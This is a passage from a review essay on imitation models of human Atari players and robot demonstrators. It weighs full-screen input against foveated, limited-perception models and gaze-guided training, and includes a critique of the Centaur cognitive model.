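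Chess also comes much closer to meeting the assumption of ample data. Dziwniel and Lu's training set has over 4,000 times as many positions as Atari-HEAD has frames for a typical game. A full-screen Atari model might learn human lapses equally well from that much play, but the existing recordings aren't enough to tell.

### Situations outside the recordings

The main objection to full-screen models is that the inequality covers only situations like those in the recordings. In the Freeway example, the full-screen model learned that players often ignore cars far from the chicken, but they did so because they usually looked near the chicken. If a new version of the game had a flashing prize in the far lanes, people would look there, notice more of the distant cars and miss more of the near ones. The full-screen model would probably go on ignoring the distant cars, because its training data gave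 it no way to distinguish between distance from the chicken and distance from where players were looking. A model with human-like vision could adjust, but only if it correctly predicted where people would look.

A full-screen model may also have relied on something that merely accompanied the player's actions, an error known as causal confusion. A model's own mistakes can also take it into situations that weren't recorded, even when the game hasn't changed, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Tagor and colleagues found this even after removing misleading inputs such as the compass. Behaviour cloning achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in a maze that took about 300 steps, 71% in one that took about 700, and 31% in a harder task that took more than 1,000. A full Atari trial can last 18,000 frames.

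Defenders of full-screen models can reply that these problems come from the data rather than the input. Yue and colleagues trained models on more than 8,300 hours of people playing a wide range of 3D games. With more data and deeper networks, the models relied more on the actual causes of the players' actions. The researchers also let a trained model play while a person watched and took over whenever it got stuck, then added the person's actions to the training data. These corrections cover situations that the model reaches but ordinary players rarely do. However, they may contain fewer human lapses, since someone watching for trouble is likely to be more alert than someone playing.

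More varied data will help a model learn human perceptual limits only if its input distinguishes the conditions that change what people notice. Yue and colleagues' players used monitors of different sizes, so the same object could take up very different visual angles. The model received every image at 192 by 192 pixels, with no indication of monitor size, so it could at best learn an average of what the different players missed. The chess model without a clock had the same problem. Its training data included many moves made in time trouble, but its input did not show how much time was left, so it blundered too rarely when the players were in a hurry.

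## The case for limiting the model to what people perceive

In *AGIL*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a person and a machine have "different perceived decision states" even when the image is the same. Supporters of limited input therefore think a model of the player should receive what the player perceived and learn how the player responded to it.

Human vision has other limits besides blurred peripheral vision. In a paper on models of human vision, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues note that people move their eyes about three times a second, take in little while the eyes are moving, overlook major changes in a scene and hold about four items in visual short-term memory.

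### Why a limit might help in new situations

In familiar play, a model that sees the full screen can in principle learn the player's lapses without sharing the perceptual limits that cause them. The reason to build in those limits is that they may still hold when the game changes. The player's policy combines perception, $P(h \mid x)$, the chance that the player perceives $h$ when the screen shows $x$, with decision, $P(a \mid h)$, the chance that the player takes action $a$ after perceiving $h$.

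A full-screen model learns only the combined result of what players notice and how they respond to it. If a new version of the game changes what players notice but not how they respond, that combined result is out of date. In a model that keeps perception and decision separate, only the perception part needs updating.

Suppose that players of the Freeway version with a flashing prize in the far lanes notice 90% of the dangerous cars near where they are looking and 30% of the others. If the prize draws their gaze away from the chicken 60% of the time, they notice only 54% of the cars close to the chicken ($0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.3$) but 66% of the distant ones. A full-screen model trained on the original game would still behave as if players noticed 90% of the close cars and 30% of the distant ones. A model with the right limit would reproduce both new figures if it also correctly predicted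 where people would look.

The same reasoning applies when only the viewing conditions change. If a player moves twice as far from the screen, every object's visual angle roughly halves and more of the game falls within sharp vision, but the full-screen model's input doesn't change. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) see the main practical attraction of models with explicit limits as that a designer could change a limit and use the model to predict how people would behave, without running a new experiment each time.

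The argument depends on players keeping the same decision rule and on the model having the right perceptual limit. Players might become more careful in the new version because the prize is worth the risk of waiting, and then even a perfect model of their eyesight would predict the wrong actions.

### Foveated images and the problem of memory

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the idea in 2018, using recordings of three people playing eight Atari games. They hypothesised that a network would predict actions better from images closer to what the player saw. To make each foveated image, they used existing software called the Space Variant Imaging system, in these steps:

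1. They gave the software the game image, the size of the screen in degrees and one recorded gaze position.
2. The software reduced the resolution of the image and blurred it away from that position, following the distribution of ganglion cells on the human retina. These cells carry signals from the eye to the brain and are most densely packed near the fovea.
3. The researchers fed the result to a network and trained it to predict the player's action, as in ordinary behaviour cloning.

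They then raised an objection to their own approach. People don't experience the world as a sharp spot surrounded by blur, because they remember what they have recently looked at. A Seaquest player, who steers a submarine among enemies, may glance at an enemy on the left, look away and then dodge it from memory. The foveated image at the moment of the dodge shows a blur where the enemy is, so a network that receives only that image lacks information the player used.

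Their solution was to supply the original image as well, through a second channel of the network. This restored anything the player might have remembered, but it also restored everything the player had missed. The model they call Foveated is therefore a full-screen model with an extra input. These are the shares of recorded actions that it predicted correctly:

| Game | Original image only | Original and foveated images | Difference (percentage points) |
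|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 54.6% | 65.1% | +10.5 |
| Seaquest | 46.0% | 51.4% | +5.4 |
| Centipede | 61.9% | 64.8% | +2.9 |
| Breakout | 81.5% | 84.2% | +2.7 |
| Venture | 46.7% | 48.7% | +2.0 |
| Enduro | 60.6% | 60.5% | −0.1 |
| Riverraid | 72.5% | 72.4% | −0.1 |
| Freeway | 96.7% | 96.4% | −0.3 |

Accuracy rose in five games and barely changed in the other three. But the foveated image also shows where the player was looking, and this probably explains most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues show two moments in Seaquest when the player is going after one of the identical enemies on the screen. The target can be inferred from the gaze position but not from the original image. Their other model, which highlighted likely gaze positions instead of imitating the retina, did at least as well in every game, so the gain did not depend on realism.

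The blur may have hidden very little, because the standard model input is already coarser than human acuity over most of the screen. The Foveated model also never played, because it depends on recorded gaze, so Zhang and colleagues reported game scores only for their other model. The experiment is good evidence that gaze helps to predict actions, but it doesn't test whether withholding part of the screen makes a model more humanlike.

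A real test would have to replace the original image with a limited memory. Zhang and colleagues suggest a recurrent network, which could receive only foveated images and keep some trace of earlier ones. They add that players may predict how remembered objects have moved since last looking at them. A memory that only stored old images would place a moving enemy where it used to be.

### CR-Eyes: a model that has to look around

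Lorenz and colleagues built CR-Eyes, a model that lacks access to the whole screen. It has to choose where to look, and it acts on the few pieces it has looked at most recently. It is based on computational rationality, a theory that treats human behaviour as the best strategy available given the limits of the body and mind. If the theory is right and the limits are realistic, a model that learns to score well under those limits should behave like a person, even if it never copies one.

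CR-Eyes is therefore not an imitation model. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and keeping those that lead to more reward. At each step, its reward is essentially

$$r = \text{points gained} - \text{pause penalty} - \text{eye-movement penalty}$$

with a larger eye-movement penalty for longer movements. The human recordings enter only when the researchers set the size of the penalties, which they tuned to match human data, and when they evaluate the result.

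At every step the model selects a game action, such as moving or firing, and an eye movement to one of 25 positions on a 5 by 5 grid. It receives the patch of the screen at that position, and its memory holds the last four patches. To train both kinds of action together, Lorenz and colleagues adapted SUGARL, Shang and Ryoo's method for "active vision", in which a machine learns where to point its camera as part of learning a task. SUGARL uses one network with separate outputs for looking and acting. Shang and Ryoo had already applied it to Atari games, but without human limits, so the gaze it produced was not meant to look human.

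Lorenz and colleagues add timing from EMMA, a model of eye movements that accounts for the time people need to move their eyes, which increases with distance, and to settle on a target and take it in. The game runs at the same speed as in the Atari-HEAD recordings, and the model can pause it too. The researchers block the pause action in some circumstances to stop the model from pausing forever.

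They tested CR-Eyes on three games. For comparison, DQN is a standard network that also learns from the score but receives the whole screen:

| Game | Non-expert people | CR-Eyes, no pausing | CR-Eyes, pausing allowed | DQN | Atari-HEAD players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 620 | 495 | 619 | 6,012 | 135,000 |
| Seaquest | 156 | 20 | 68 | 5,286 | 64,710 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,087 | 5,112 | 8,649 | 19,950 | 77,185 |

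In Asterix and H.E.R.O., CR-Eyes scored about as well as non-expert people. In Seaquest, it scored less than half as much as they did, even with pausing, and the Atari-HEAD players scored about 950 times as much as it did. These gaps don't show how much the visual limits lowered its scores. DQN also scored far below the Atari-HEAD players, and it trained on 200 million samples, while CR-Eyes trained for three million steps. To isolate the effect of the limits, researchers would need to train the same network for the same time with the whole screen visible.

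CR-Eyes scored higher in all three games when it was allowed to pause, but pausing can't explain the increase in H.E.R.O., because there the model learned never to pause. In the other two games it paused rarely, as people did, but mostly shortly before it lost, whereas people mostly paused in complicated situations.

The gaze results are more informative than the scores. CR-Eyes and the human players soon reach different situations, so the researchers could not compare their gaze frame by frame. Instead, they trained a network on Atari-HEAD to predict where people would look and applied it to the games that CR-Eyes had played. They compared the predicted human gaze maps, which they call saliency maps, with those of CR-Eyes and found close agreement early in the game and somewhat less later. The predictions may be unreliable in situations that skilled players rarely reached.

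The agreement disappeared when they looked at scanpaths, the order in which the eyes visit different places. In one stretch of Asterix, the player's character was in the top left corner while CR-Eyes kept looking at an empty area in the middle right. It regularly missed approaching enemies that people would have checked. A gaze map can hide this because it adds up where the eyes went without recording when. If a person looks at an enemy before it arrives and a model looks at the same spot after it has gone, their maps are identical. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that gaze maps alone are not enough to judge whether a model looks around as people do.

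They suggest two causes. People look ahead to where something is about to happen, but CR-Eyes may not have learned enough about how the game works to do this. It also has no peripheral vision. If each patch fills one cell of the grid, it covers about 9 by 6 degrees, which is much wider than the fovea, but the model receives nothing from the other 96% of the screen. A person may notice something moving away from where they are looking and glance at it, whereas CR-Eyes has to find an approaching enemy by chance or habit.

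CR-Eyes's memory also only loosely resembles human memory. People can hold four objects in visual short-term memory, but CR-Eyes holds four patches, each of which may contain several objects or none. If it looks at the same place for four steps, it remembers only that place. CR-Eyes tests one crude set of limits, so its unnatural scanpaths are weak evidence against using better ones.

### The dispute over Centaur

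Psychologists have had a similar argument about a much larger model that has no built-in human limits. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur receives each experiment as text and predicts the participant's next response. It predicted the responses of new participants better than existing cognitive models in all but one experiment. It also predicted responses well in experiments whose cover story or structure had changed.

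Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) replied in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and so behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Their clearest example is digit span, a task in which people try to repeat a list of digits. Centaur had predicted human performance on this task better than a specialised model. Bowers (2025) reports that when the researchers made the lists longer, Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. Peters (2025) adds in *Large-scale models*, a lecture summarising the tests, that it could retain lists of up to 64 digits without error. When it failed, it lost the whole list. The researchers also told it to have perfect memory, an instruction no person could follow.

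*CogBattery* (2026) gave memory tests to people and 54 language models. People repeated nine-digit lists with 33% accuracy, compared with 75% for the models. But when repeating three digits backwards, people reached 96% and the models only 61%. A cap on the models' memory could bring their accuracy on nine-digit lists down to the human level, but it would not help them repeat digits backwards.

Centaur has an obvious advantage in digit span because the digits stay in its input while it answers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that this input has no limit close to the three or four items people retain, and that its contents don't fade or interfere with each other. A person who could read the list while answering would also get 256 digits right. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) makes the related complaint about the whole project that nobody had given people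 the text versions of the experiments that Centaur received. The digit-span result therefore partly reflects a difference in input. Like a model that sees the full screen, Centaur has permanent access to something that the person saw once and had to remember.

The evidence on reaction times is harder to reconcile. The NOMIS Foundation, in *AI that thinks like us*, reports that Centaur predicts them "with surprising precision". Bowers says that it does "terribly" at this on a task in which people respond to a series of signals, and that it will answer accurately within one millisecond if asked to. Both could be partly right. People tend to be slower when a choice is difficult, so a model that recognises difficult choices could predict which responses will be slow without having a minimum reaction time. Orr and colleagues observe that Centaur makes no commitment about how long any mental process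 should take, and that its speed depends on the computer running it. CR-Eyes, by contrast, needs time to move its gaze across the screen.

Binz's published answer to critics addresses Centaur's purpose more than these tests. In The New York Times (2025), Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory of the mind but hoped it could serve as a benchmark for theories. Binz also said the team was enlarging its collection of experiments fivefold. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), the team has since used Centaur as a benchmark, improving an interpretable model of one task step by step until it predicted almost as well as Centaur.

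That is a good answer to the complaint that Centaur explains nothing, but a weaker answer to the digit-span test, because Binz and colleagues say Centaur can predict behaviour in new experiments. Musslick (2025) accepts that a simulator of human participants need not explain anything, just as the program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But Musslick requires such a simulator to reproduce human behaviour beyond known experiments, and no human participant repeats 256 digits after one hearing.

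More data might fix this failure. If the new collection includes lists of many lengths, Centaur could learn how quickly people's accuracy falls, much as a chess model given the clock learned how often people blunder. Even then, it would have learned the limit's effects only for digit lists, and might still fail on a different kind of memory task. The right built-in limit could cover both. But on the original lists, Centaur predicted people better than the specialised cognitive model did. So far, neither approach has predicted people best both inside and outside the familiar range.

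### When a wrong limit is worse than none

The Freeway example can show how much it matters to get the details right. The table gives the share of dangerous cars that people notice, near the chicken and far from it, and the share counted as noticed in each model. Like CR-Eyes, the "too strict" models receive no information from outside the point of gaze. "Old gaze" means that the model is built on the assumption that people keep looking near the chicken after the prize appears.

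| | Original game: near / far | With the prize: near / far |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% / 30% | 54% / 66% |
| Full-screen model | 90% / 30% | 90% / 30% |
| Right limit, right gaze | 90% / 30% | 54% / 66% |
| Right limit, old gaze | 90% / 30% | 90% / 30% |
| Too strict, right gaze | 90% / 0% | 36% / 54% |
| Too strict, old gaze | 90% / 0% | 90% / 0% |

In the original game, the strict limit is worse than none because it excludes distant cars that players sometimes notice. With the prize, even the strict limit beats the full-screen model as long as the gaze is right, but it does worst when the gaze is wrong too. Even the right limit brings no benefit if the model's gaze is wrong. Predicting where people look in new situations is therefore as important as modelling the eye, and CR-Eyes failed most clearly at this prediction.

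A limit that is too strict harms an imitation model more than one that is too loose, because training cannot restore what the researcher removed, as with the tail lights in the driving example. When the limit is too loose, the model receives some things the player missed, but it can still learn in training that they had little effect on the player's actions. A researcher who is unsure how much players perceived should therefore leave in anything they might have seen or remembered.

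The drawback of this caution is that a very loose limit barely restricts the model. Zhang and colleagues' limit became that loose when they added the original image. A limit is worth imposing when the model has to predict people in conditions the recordings don't cover and there is independent evidence of what people perceive and where they will look. Without that evidence, a full-screen model is the safer choice for predicting familiar play.

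## The case for using gaze to guide training without limiting the input

A model can receive the whole screen and still learn from where the player was looking. Supporters of this approach treat gaze as a hint about which parts of the image mattered to the player. Without gaze data, a network has to infer this from the player's actions alone, which is hard when the important object is a ball a few pixels wide.

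People who favor using gaze to guide training can accept that hiding part of the screen never lowers the lowest possible loss. They want to use gaze to bring the network closer to that minimum when recordings are scarce. Some researchers supply gaze as an extra input, while others add it to the training loss.

### Gaze as an extra input

*AGIL* has two stages. Zhang and colleagues first trained a gaze network to predict where a person would look, given four consecutive frames and a measure of the motion between frames. Its output is a gaze map $G$, and training reduces the difference between $G$ and the recorded gaze map $Q$, essentially

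$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,G)=\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{G_i}$$

where the sum runs over the pixels. They then trained an action network with two channels. One channel receives the original image $I$, and the other receives the image multiplied by the gaze map, pixel by pixel:

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\phi_1(I)+\phi_2(I\odot G)\big]$$

Here $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the layers that extract features in each channel, and later layers turn $z$ into a probability for each action. In the second channel, a pixel of brightness 0.8 keeps that value where the map equals 1 but drops to 0.04 where the map equals 0.05. The first channel still contains the pixel at 0.8.

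Zhang and colleagues preferred predicted gaze to recorded gaze partly because a recorded gaze point is a single, noisy location, while a player may be attending to several objects. During play, the gaze network supplies the gaze map that *AGIL* needs for each frame, so no eye tracker is necessary.

The gaze network learns quickly. After training on one 15-minute trial, it scored above 0.94 in seven of eight games on a standard measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. It also learns the habits of individual players. The average correlation between its predictions and actual gaze was 0.48 for the player it was trained on and 0.39 for other players.

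When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to all 20 Atari-HEAD games, it raised average action-match accuracy from 59% to 66% and game scores by an average of 115%.

*AGIL* uses gaze on every frame, even though gaze is sometimes uninformative. Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani (2020), in *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games*, point out that people take in no visual information while their eyes are moving, and may look at an object without attending to it. Their network, SEA, has a gate that learns when to use the predicted gaze map:

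$$c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A small network computes $h$ from features of the game image. The action network receives those features together with $c\,G$, so it has the gaze map when $c$ is 1 and only the image features when $c$ is 0. The gate is closed by default and opens only where gaze proved useful during training.

In Breakout, the gate opened as the ball fell towards the paddle and closed once the ball rose again. Across six games, it was open on 7% to 37% of frames. SEA needs the gaze network during play, as *AGIL* does. It scored higher than *AGIL* in five games and about the same in Breakout. A version whose gate opened at random scored lower than SEA in all six games, so the gate's learned timing was useful.

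### Gaze as part of the loss

A third method, the coverage-based gaze loss (CGL), uses gaze only in training. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, added a second term to the usual loss:

$$L=-(1-\alpha)\log p(a\mid x)+\alpha\sum_i g_i\log\frac{g_i}{f_i}$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the player's action $a$. In the second, $g_i$ is the share of the gaze map at position $i$, and $f_i$ is the share of the network's activity there, measured in the last layer that preserves the layout of the image. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the gaze term counts. After training, the model runs without recorded or predicted gaze. *GABRIL* also uses gaze only in training.

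Saran and colleagues wanted to penalise the network for ignoring places where the player looked, but not for responding to other places, because players can use things they remember or attend to without looking at them directly. The formula achieves this only in part. If all the gaze falls on one region, the second term is 0.69 when half of the network's activity is in that region and 0.11 when nine-tenths is. Because the shares must add up to one, the network can reduce this penalty only by lowering the share of its activity elsewhere. A small $\alpha$ keeps this effect weak, and the rest of the image stays in the input.

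They tested CGL with three learning methods on the Atari-HEAD games and reported the average gain in game score for each. The gain was 95% for behaviour cloning and 343% for behaviour cloning from observation, a variant that receives only the screen images and has to infer the player's actions. It was 390% for T-REX, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that infers a reward from recordings ranked by score and then trains a new player to earn that reward.

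### Why the averages look so large

Those three averages come from different amounts of data, and a few games with very low starting scores dominate them. The medians below are calculated from the published results for each game.

| Method given gaze | Play per game | Average gain | Median gain | Largest gain in one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, with *AGIL* | all recordings | 115% | 52% | Breakout, from 1.3 to 16.1 |
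| Behaviour cloning, with CGL | 15 minutes | 95% | 47% | Montezuma's Revenge, from 100 to 1,200 |
| Behaviour cloning from observation, with CGL | 300 minutes | 343% | 11% | Centipede, from 184 to 8,391 |
| T-REX, with CGL | 30 minutes | 390% | 71% | Frostbite, from 1 to 37 |

The Frostbite result counts as a gain of 3,567%, although the human players averaged 31,732 points. In Asterix, CGL raised the T-REX score from 5,023 to 66,445, more than half of the human players' average. This improvement is far more important, but it counts as a gain of only 1,223%.

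A percentage gain also can't be calculated from a starting score of zero, so the average covers 18 games for behaviour cloning from observation and 16 for T-REX. Saran and colleagues say that omitting the other games makes their averages too low. Some of the omitted gains were substantial, but others were small. The T-REX score rose from 0 to 759 in Seaquest and from 0 to 0.07 in Freeway.

Some of *AGIL*'s improvement came from its larger network. To measure this, Saran and colleagues gave the second channel an ordinary copy of the image instead of the masked one. With 300 minutes of play, this network scored 28% higher than behaviour cloning on average, compared with 52% for the version with gaze.

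They also replaced the gaze maps in CGL with maps of whatever had just moved on the screen. For behaviour cloning from observation with 300 minutes of play, motion maps brought an average gain of 213% and gaze maps 344%. Centipede accounts for the whole difference, since both kinds of map brought an average gain of 108% across the other 16 games with figures for both. For this learning method, gaze may have helped mostly by directing the network to moving objects.

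The baselines are also unstable. In eight of the 20 games, plain behaviour cloning scored lower with 300 minutes of recordings than with 15. Thammineni and colleagues' plain model scored 528 in Centipede, while the one in *Atari-HEAD* scored 6,169. CGL has a further advantage over its baseline because Saran and colleagues tried seven values of $\alpha$ for behaviour cloning with CGL, and the plain network had no such setting to tune. Even so, CGL beat plain behaviour cloning in 19 games with the smaller dataset and in all 20 with the larger one, which is better evidence than the size of the averages.

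### Guiding robots with gaze

Robotics researchers have since applied the same idea to vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, used a loss much like CGL's:

$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\sum_j G_j\log\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

The model divides each camera image into patches, typically 256. $S_j$ is the share of the model's attention on patch $j$, given the instruction, and $G_j$ is the share of human gaze predicted for that patch. The model needs no gaze data after training.

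Robot recordings rarely include eye tracking, so Pani and Yang used a network that predicts gaze from video. Its gaze maps show where a person would probably look, which may differ from where the demonstrators looked.

They also tried foveated images, which makes the study a rare comparison between guiding a model with gaze and limiting its input. They used LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm must pick up a bowl from various places and put it on a plate.

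| Images | Attention target in training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | none | 85.9% |
| Blurred away from the predicted gaze | none | 78.5% |
| Full | predicted gaze | 95.5% |
| Full | equal attention to every patch | 57.1% |

The foveated version changed only the images, so it should be compared with the plain model, which scored 85.9%. Blurring lowered that figure by 7.4 percentage points, while adding the gaze loss to the plain model raised it by 9.6. The 17-point gap between the foveated and gaze-guided models combines both effects, so it overstates the effect of blurring alone.

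The foveated model did worse than the plain one in all ten tasks. Its largest drop, from 80% to 65%, came when the bowl was in a drawer. With the gaze loss, success rose in four tasks, fell in two and stayed the same in four. Just over half of the average gain came from the task with the bowl next to the plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%.

Pani and Yang suggest that blurring removed useful context, such as the shape of the table and other places to grip the bowl. The limit was also harsher than a person's, because they kept each image sharp only around the single most likely gaze position and the model had no memory of earlier images. They describe the blurring as part of training but don't specify whether they also blurred the test images. If they didn't, the mismatch may explain some of the drop in performance. The result is good evidence that this kind of foveation makes a robot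 less capable, but it leaves open whether a better limit would make one more humanlike.

Gaze guidance helped only when it was weak. Across four sets of simulated tasks, average success rose from 82.0% without gaze to 90.8% with $\lambda$, the strength of the guidance, at 0.001. It was only 82.2% with $\lambda$ at 0.01, and fell to 41.6% at 10. A model that has to copy human gaze closely apparently loses information it needs.

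The paper is inconsistent about physical robots. Its main text reports gains of 8 to 12 percentage points on three real tasks, but its supplement says the method had not yet been evaluated on a physical robot. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, although two of the researchers worked on both studies. Twenty people controlled a robot while watching its cameras on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers then trained models with and without this gaze data and tested each 100 times on 18 tasks. Training with gaze raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6% and improved performance on every task.

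In half of those attempts, the researchers changed the scene, for instance by moving objects or adding unfamiliar ones. The gain was 10 percentage points in the changed scenes and 11 in the familiar ones. So gaze guidance still helped in the changed scenes, but it didn't make the models less sensitive to the changes.

The source of the gaze mattered too. In six of the tasks, average success was 59.5% without gaze, 67.2% with predicted gaze and 73.5% with the operators' own gaze. Training the model to attend to the centre of the image reduced success to 55.5%, so the operators' gaze contained information that a generic centre map lacked.

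The operators in *GazeAct* also had a perceptual limit much simpler than blurred vision. They could see only one of three camera views at a time, but the model received all three. *GazeAct* estimated where the operator's gaze point would fall in each view and used all three positions in training. This makes sense for building a capable robot, but a model meant to reproduce the operators' mistakes would need data on which view was on the screen.

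### Better play may be less human

Most of these results measure success at the task. Neither robot study measured how closely the robot's behaviour resembled a person's, and Saran and colleagues reported only game scores. A gaze-guided model may score higher because it imitates the player better, or because it avoids mistakes the player would have made.

SEA can score higher than plain behaviour cloning while imitating players less accurately. In Breakout, it matched the players' actions on only 59.5% of frames, compared with 79% for behaviour cloning and 80% for always choosing the most common action, but it scored 7.1 points to behaviour cloning's 1.8. SEA had a higher average score than behaviour cloning in all six games, but lower accuracy in three.

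Thammineni and colleagues explain that several actions can be equally good, and that moving the paddle while the ball is rising doesn't affect the score. This is a fair defence if the aim is to win, but a model meant to predict a person should reproduce those harmless movements too.

*AGIL* has a better claim to fidelity because it also raised accuracy. However, its larger network and extra frames may explain part of the gain, and Krauss and Yairi found only a small benefit from adding recorded gaze.

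With ample data and a flexible enough network, adding a gaze term to the loss cannot improve the fit to the players' actions and may worsen it. The term can therefore make the model more faithful to the players only when data is scarce or training is imperfect. To test for such a gain, a researcher could train the same network with and without the gaze term on increasing amounts of play, then compare the cross-entropy loss on held-out recordings.

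In Freeway, gaze guidance could make the model play better or worse than the people it imitates. Suppose again that players wait for 30% of the dangerous cars far from the chicken, so a model that matched them would do the same. If guidance teaches the network that these cars matter, the model may wait for all of them and score better than the players. But players usually look near the chicken, so guidance may instead teach the network to ignore distant cars, and the model will then collide with them more often than people do.

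### When gaze points to the wrong place

Gaze guidance assumes that people look at what they are using. Saran and colleagues treat whatever a person looks at as important, though they allow that things outside the gaze may matter too. Thammineni and colleagues reject the idea that looking is enough, since a person can look at an object without attending to it. People can also attend to something without looking at it, which is called covert attention. A Freeway player may watch the chicken while following a car from the corner of the eye, and the gaze map will then mark the chicken but omit the car that determined the player's next move.

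People also look ahead. In Thammineni and colleagues' Breakout example, the predicted gaze moved to the bricks as soon as the ball left the paddle. A mask like *AGIL*'s would then brighten the bricks and dim the ball. The gaze shift contains information about where the player expected the ball to go, but multiplying the image by the gaze map highlights only what is already there.

Keeping the full image lets the network recover from such errors, but it also means the model has no perceptual limit. In the version of Freeway with the flashing prize, a model trained with CGL would have no information showing that people now looked at the far lanes. AGIL and SEA are more adaptable, because a researcher could retrain the gaze network on people looking at the new version without recording any new actions. However, their action networks would still receive every car at full sharpness, and nothing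 would make them miss the cars that people no longer noticed.

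## How much players rely on what they are not looking at

How much of the information a player used would be lost by hiding everything far from the gaze depends on how often players act on things they see only from the corner of the eye. Krauss and Yairi tried to find this out by training networks on the Atari-HEAD recordings with and without the part of the screen away from the player's gaze.

### Hiding the periphery from a network

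For each of the 20 games, they trained six networks to predict the player's action. Every network received the current moment as two consecutive frames. The networks differed in three other respects:

- Periphery: four networks received the whole screen, and two received only a circle about six degrees in radius around the gaze. Outside the circle, the researchers substituted the average of all frames, so fixed scenery stayed roughly visible but moving objects disappeared.
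- Gaze maps: some networks also received four images marking where the player was looking, with spots of different widths.
- Past frames: some networks received three earlier moments, 0.75 seconds apart. If a network had only the circle, its past frames also showed only the area around the player's gaze at the time.

Both networks with the circle also received gaze maps, because the position of the circle already reveals the gaze.

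Raw accuracy is hard to compare across games, since always choosing the commonest action works much better in some games than in others. Krauss and Yairi therefore measured each loss as a share of the network's lead over that simple strategy:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{\text{accuracy with the input}-\text{accuracy without it}}{\text{accuracy with the input}-\text{share of the commonest action}}$$

Suppose the most common action makes up 40% of frames and the network with every input is right 70% of the time, a lead of 30 points. A 35.27% drop in that lead removes 10.6 points, leaving an accuracy of about 59.4%. For each network, the table gives the median drop across the 20 games relative to the network with every input, and applies it to this example.

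| Screen | Gaze maps | Past frames | Median drop | Accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Yes | Yes | none | 70.0% |
| Whole | Yes | No | 1.52% | 69.5% |
| Whole | No | Yes | 2.11% | 69.4% |
| Whole | No | No | 4.13% | 68.8% |
| Circle | Yes | Yes | 35.27% | 59.4% |
| Circle | Yes | No | 41.59% | 57.5% |

The paper's abstract calls these "prediction-accuracy drops", which makes them sound larger than they are. In the example, accuracy falls by about 15% of its original value, not 35%. In a game where the most common action accounts for 80% of frames and the full network is right 86% of the time, the same 35% drop would be only 2.1 percentage points.

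Hiding the periphery lowered accuracy in all 20 games. The median drop was 35.27% for networks with past frames and 43.90% for networks without them. Removing gaze maps lowered accuracy by only 2.11% to 2.76%.

The drop from removing past frames ranges from 1.52% to 15.51%, depending on whether the network has the periphery. An enemy that the player looked at a second ago is usually still on the screen, so a network with the whole screen can find it in the current frame. A network with only the circle has no record of it except in past frames. Removing them from that network caused the 15.51% drop, which Krauss and Yairi think is closer to the real contribution of past frames.

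The periphery's large effect is less surprising given its size. A circle six degrees in radius has an area of 113 square degrees, about 9% of the screen, and part of it falls off the screen when the player looks near an edge. Removing everything outside the circle therefore removed at least 91% of the image, but only 35% to 44% of the networks' lead. For its size, the area around the gaze was far more useful than the rest of the screen.

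Krauss and Yairi conclude that peripheral information made "by far the strongest contribution", but they compared it only with gaze maps and past frames. No network received the periphery without the centre, so the study can't show whether peripheral or central vision matters more. They list this as a limitation and plan to add the missing condition.

### When the periphery mattered

The medians combine frames in which the periphery was essential with frames in which it made no difference. To separate them, Krauss and Yairi took the probability that each of the six networks gave to the player's actual action in each frame. An algorithm then sorted the frames from all the games into five groups, putting frames with similar sets of six probabilities together. The researchers named the groups afterwards.

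| Group | Share of frames | How the networks did |
|---|---|---|
| Focus decides | 32.5% | Gave the player's action a probability of up to about 95%, with little loss when the periphery was hidden |
| Periphery decides | 23.0% | About 85%, falling below 40% without the periphery |
| Unpredictable | 17.5% | About 10%, perhaps because of inattention or slips of the hand |
| Complex decision | 14.9% | About 40%, with some reliance on the periphery |
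| Intent-driven | 12.1% | Did worse without gaze maps but better without the periphery |

A frame from Space Invaders illustrates the group in which correct prediction depends on the periphery. The player is looking at the aliens near the top of the screen while the cannon sits under a shield. The player moves right to attack. All four networks that receive the whole screen predict this move. The two that receive only the circle predict that the player will fire at once, because they have little or no information about the shield. Krauss and Yairi note that the player could have known about the shield from peripheral vision or short-term memory. The player had also been steering the cannon and may have known where it was without seeing it. The example shows a player using information from outside the circle, but not necessarily seeing it at that moment.

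Some of the groups are barely distinct. A silhouette score measures how much closer a frame is to its own group than to the nearest other one. It is near 1 when the group is well separated and near 0 when the frame lies on the border between two groups. The average score was 0.59 for frames where focus decides and 0.52 for unpredictable frames, but only 0.10 for complex decisions and 0.08 for intent-driven ones. The researchers also set the number of groups in advance, so the algorithm would have returned five whether or not players had five ways of deciding.

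The intent-driven group may be partly a product of the sorting. An extra input can make a network perform worse in particular frames, and sorting frames by how well each network did tends to group those frames together. Krauss and Yairi suggest that in the intent-driven group, the player's focus and intentions mattered more than the rest of the screen. That fits their example from Freeway, in which the player looks at the chicken and waits for a car to pass, but the low silhouette score makes this interpretation tentative for the group as a whole.

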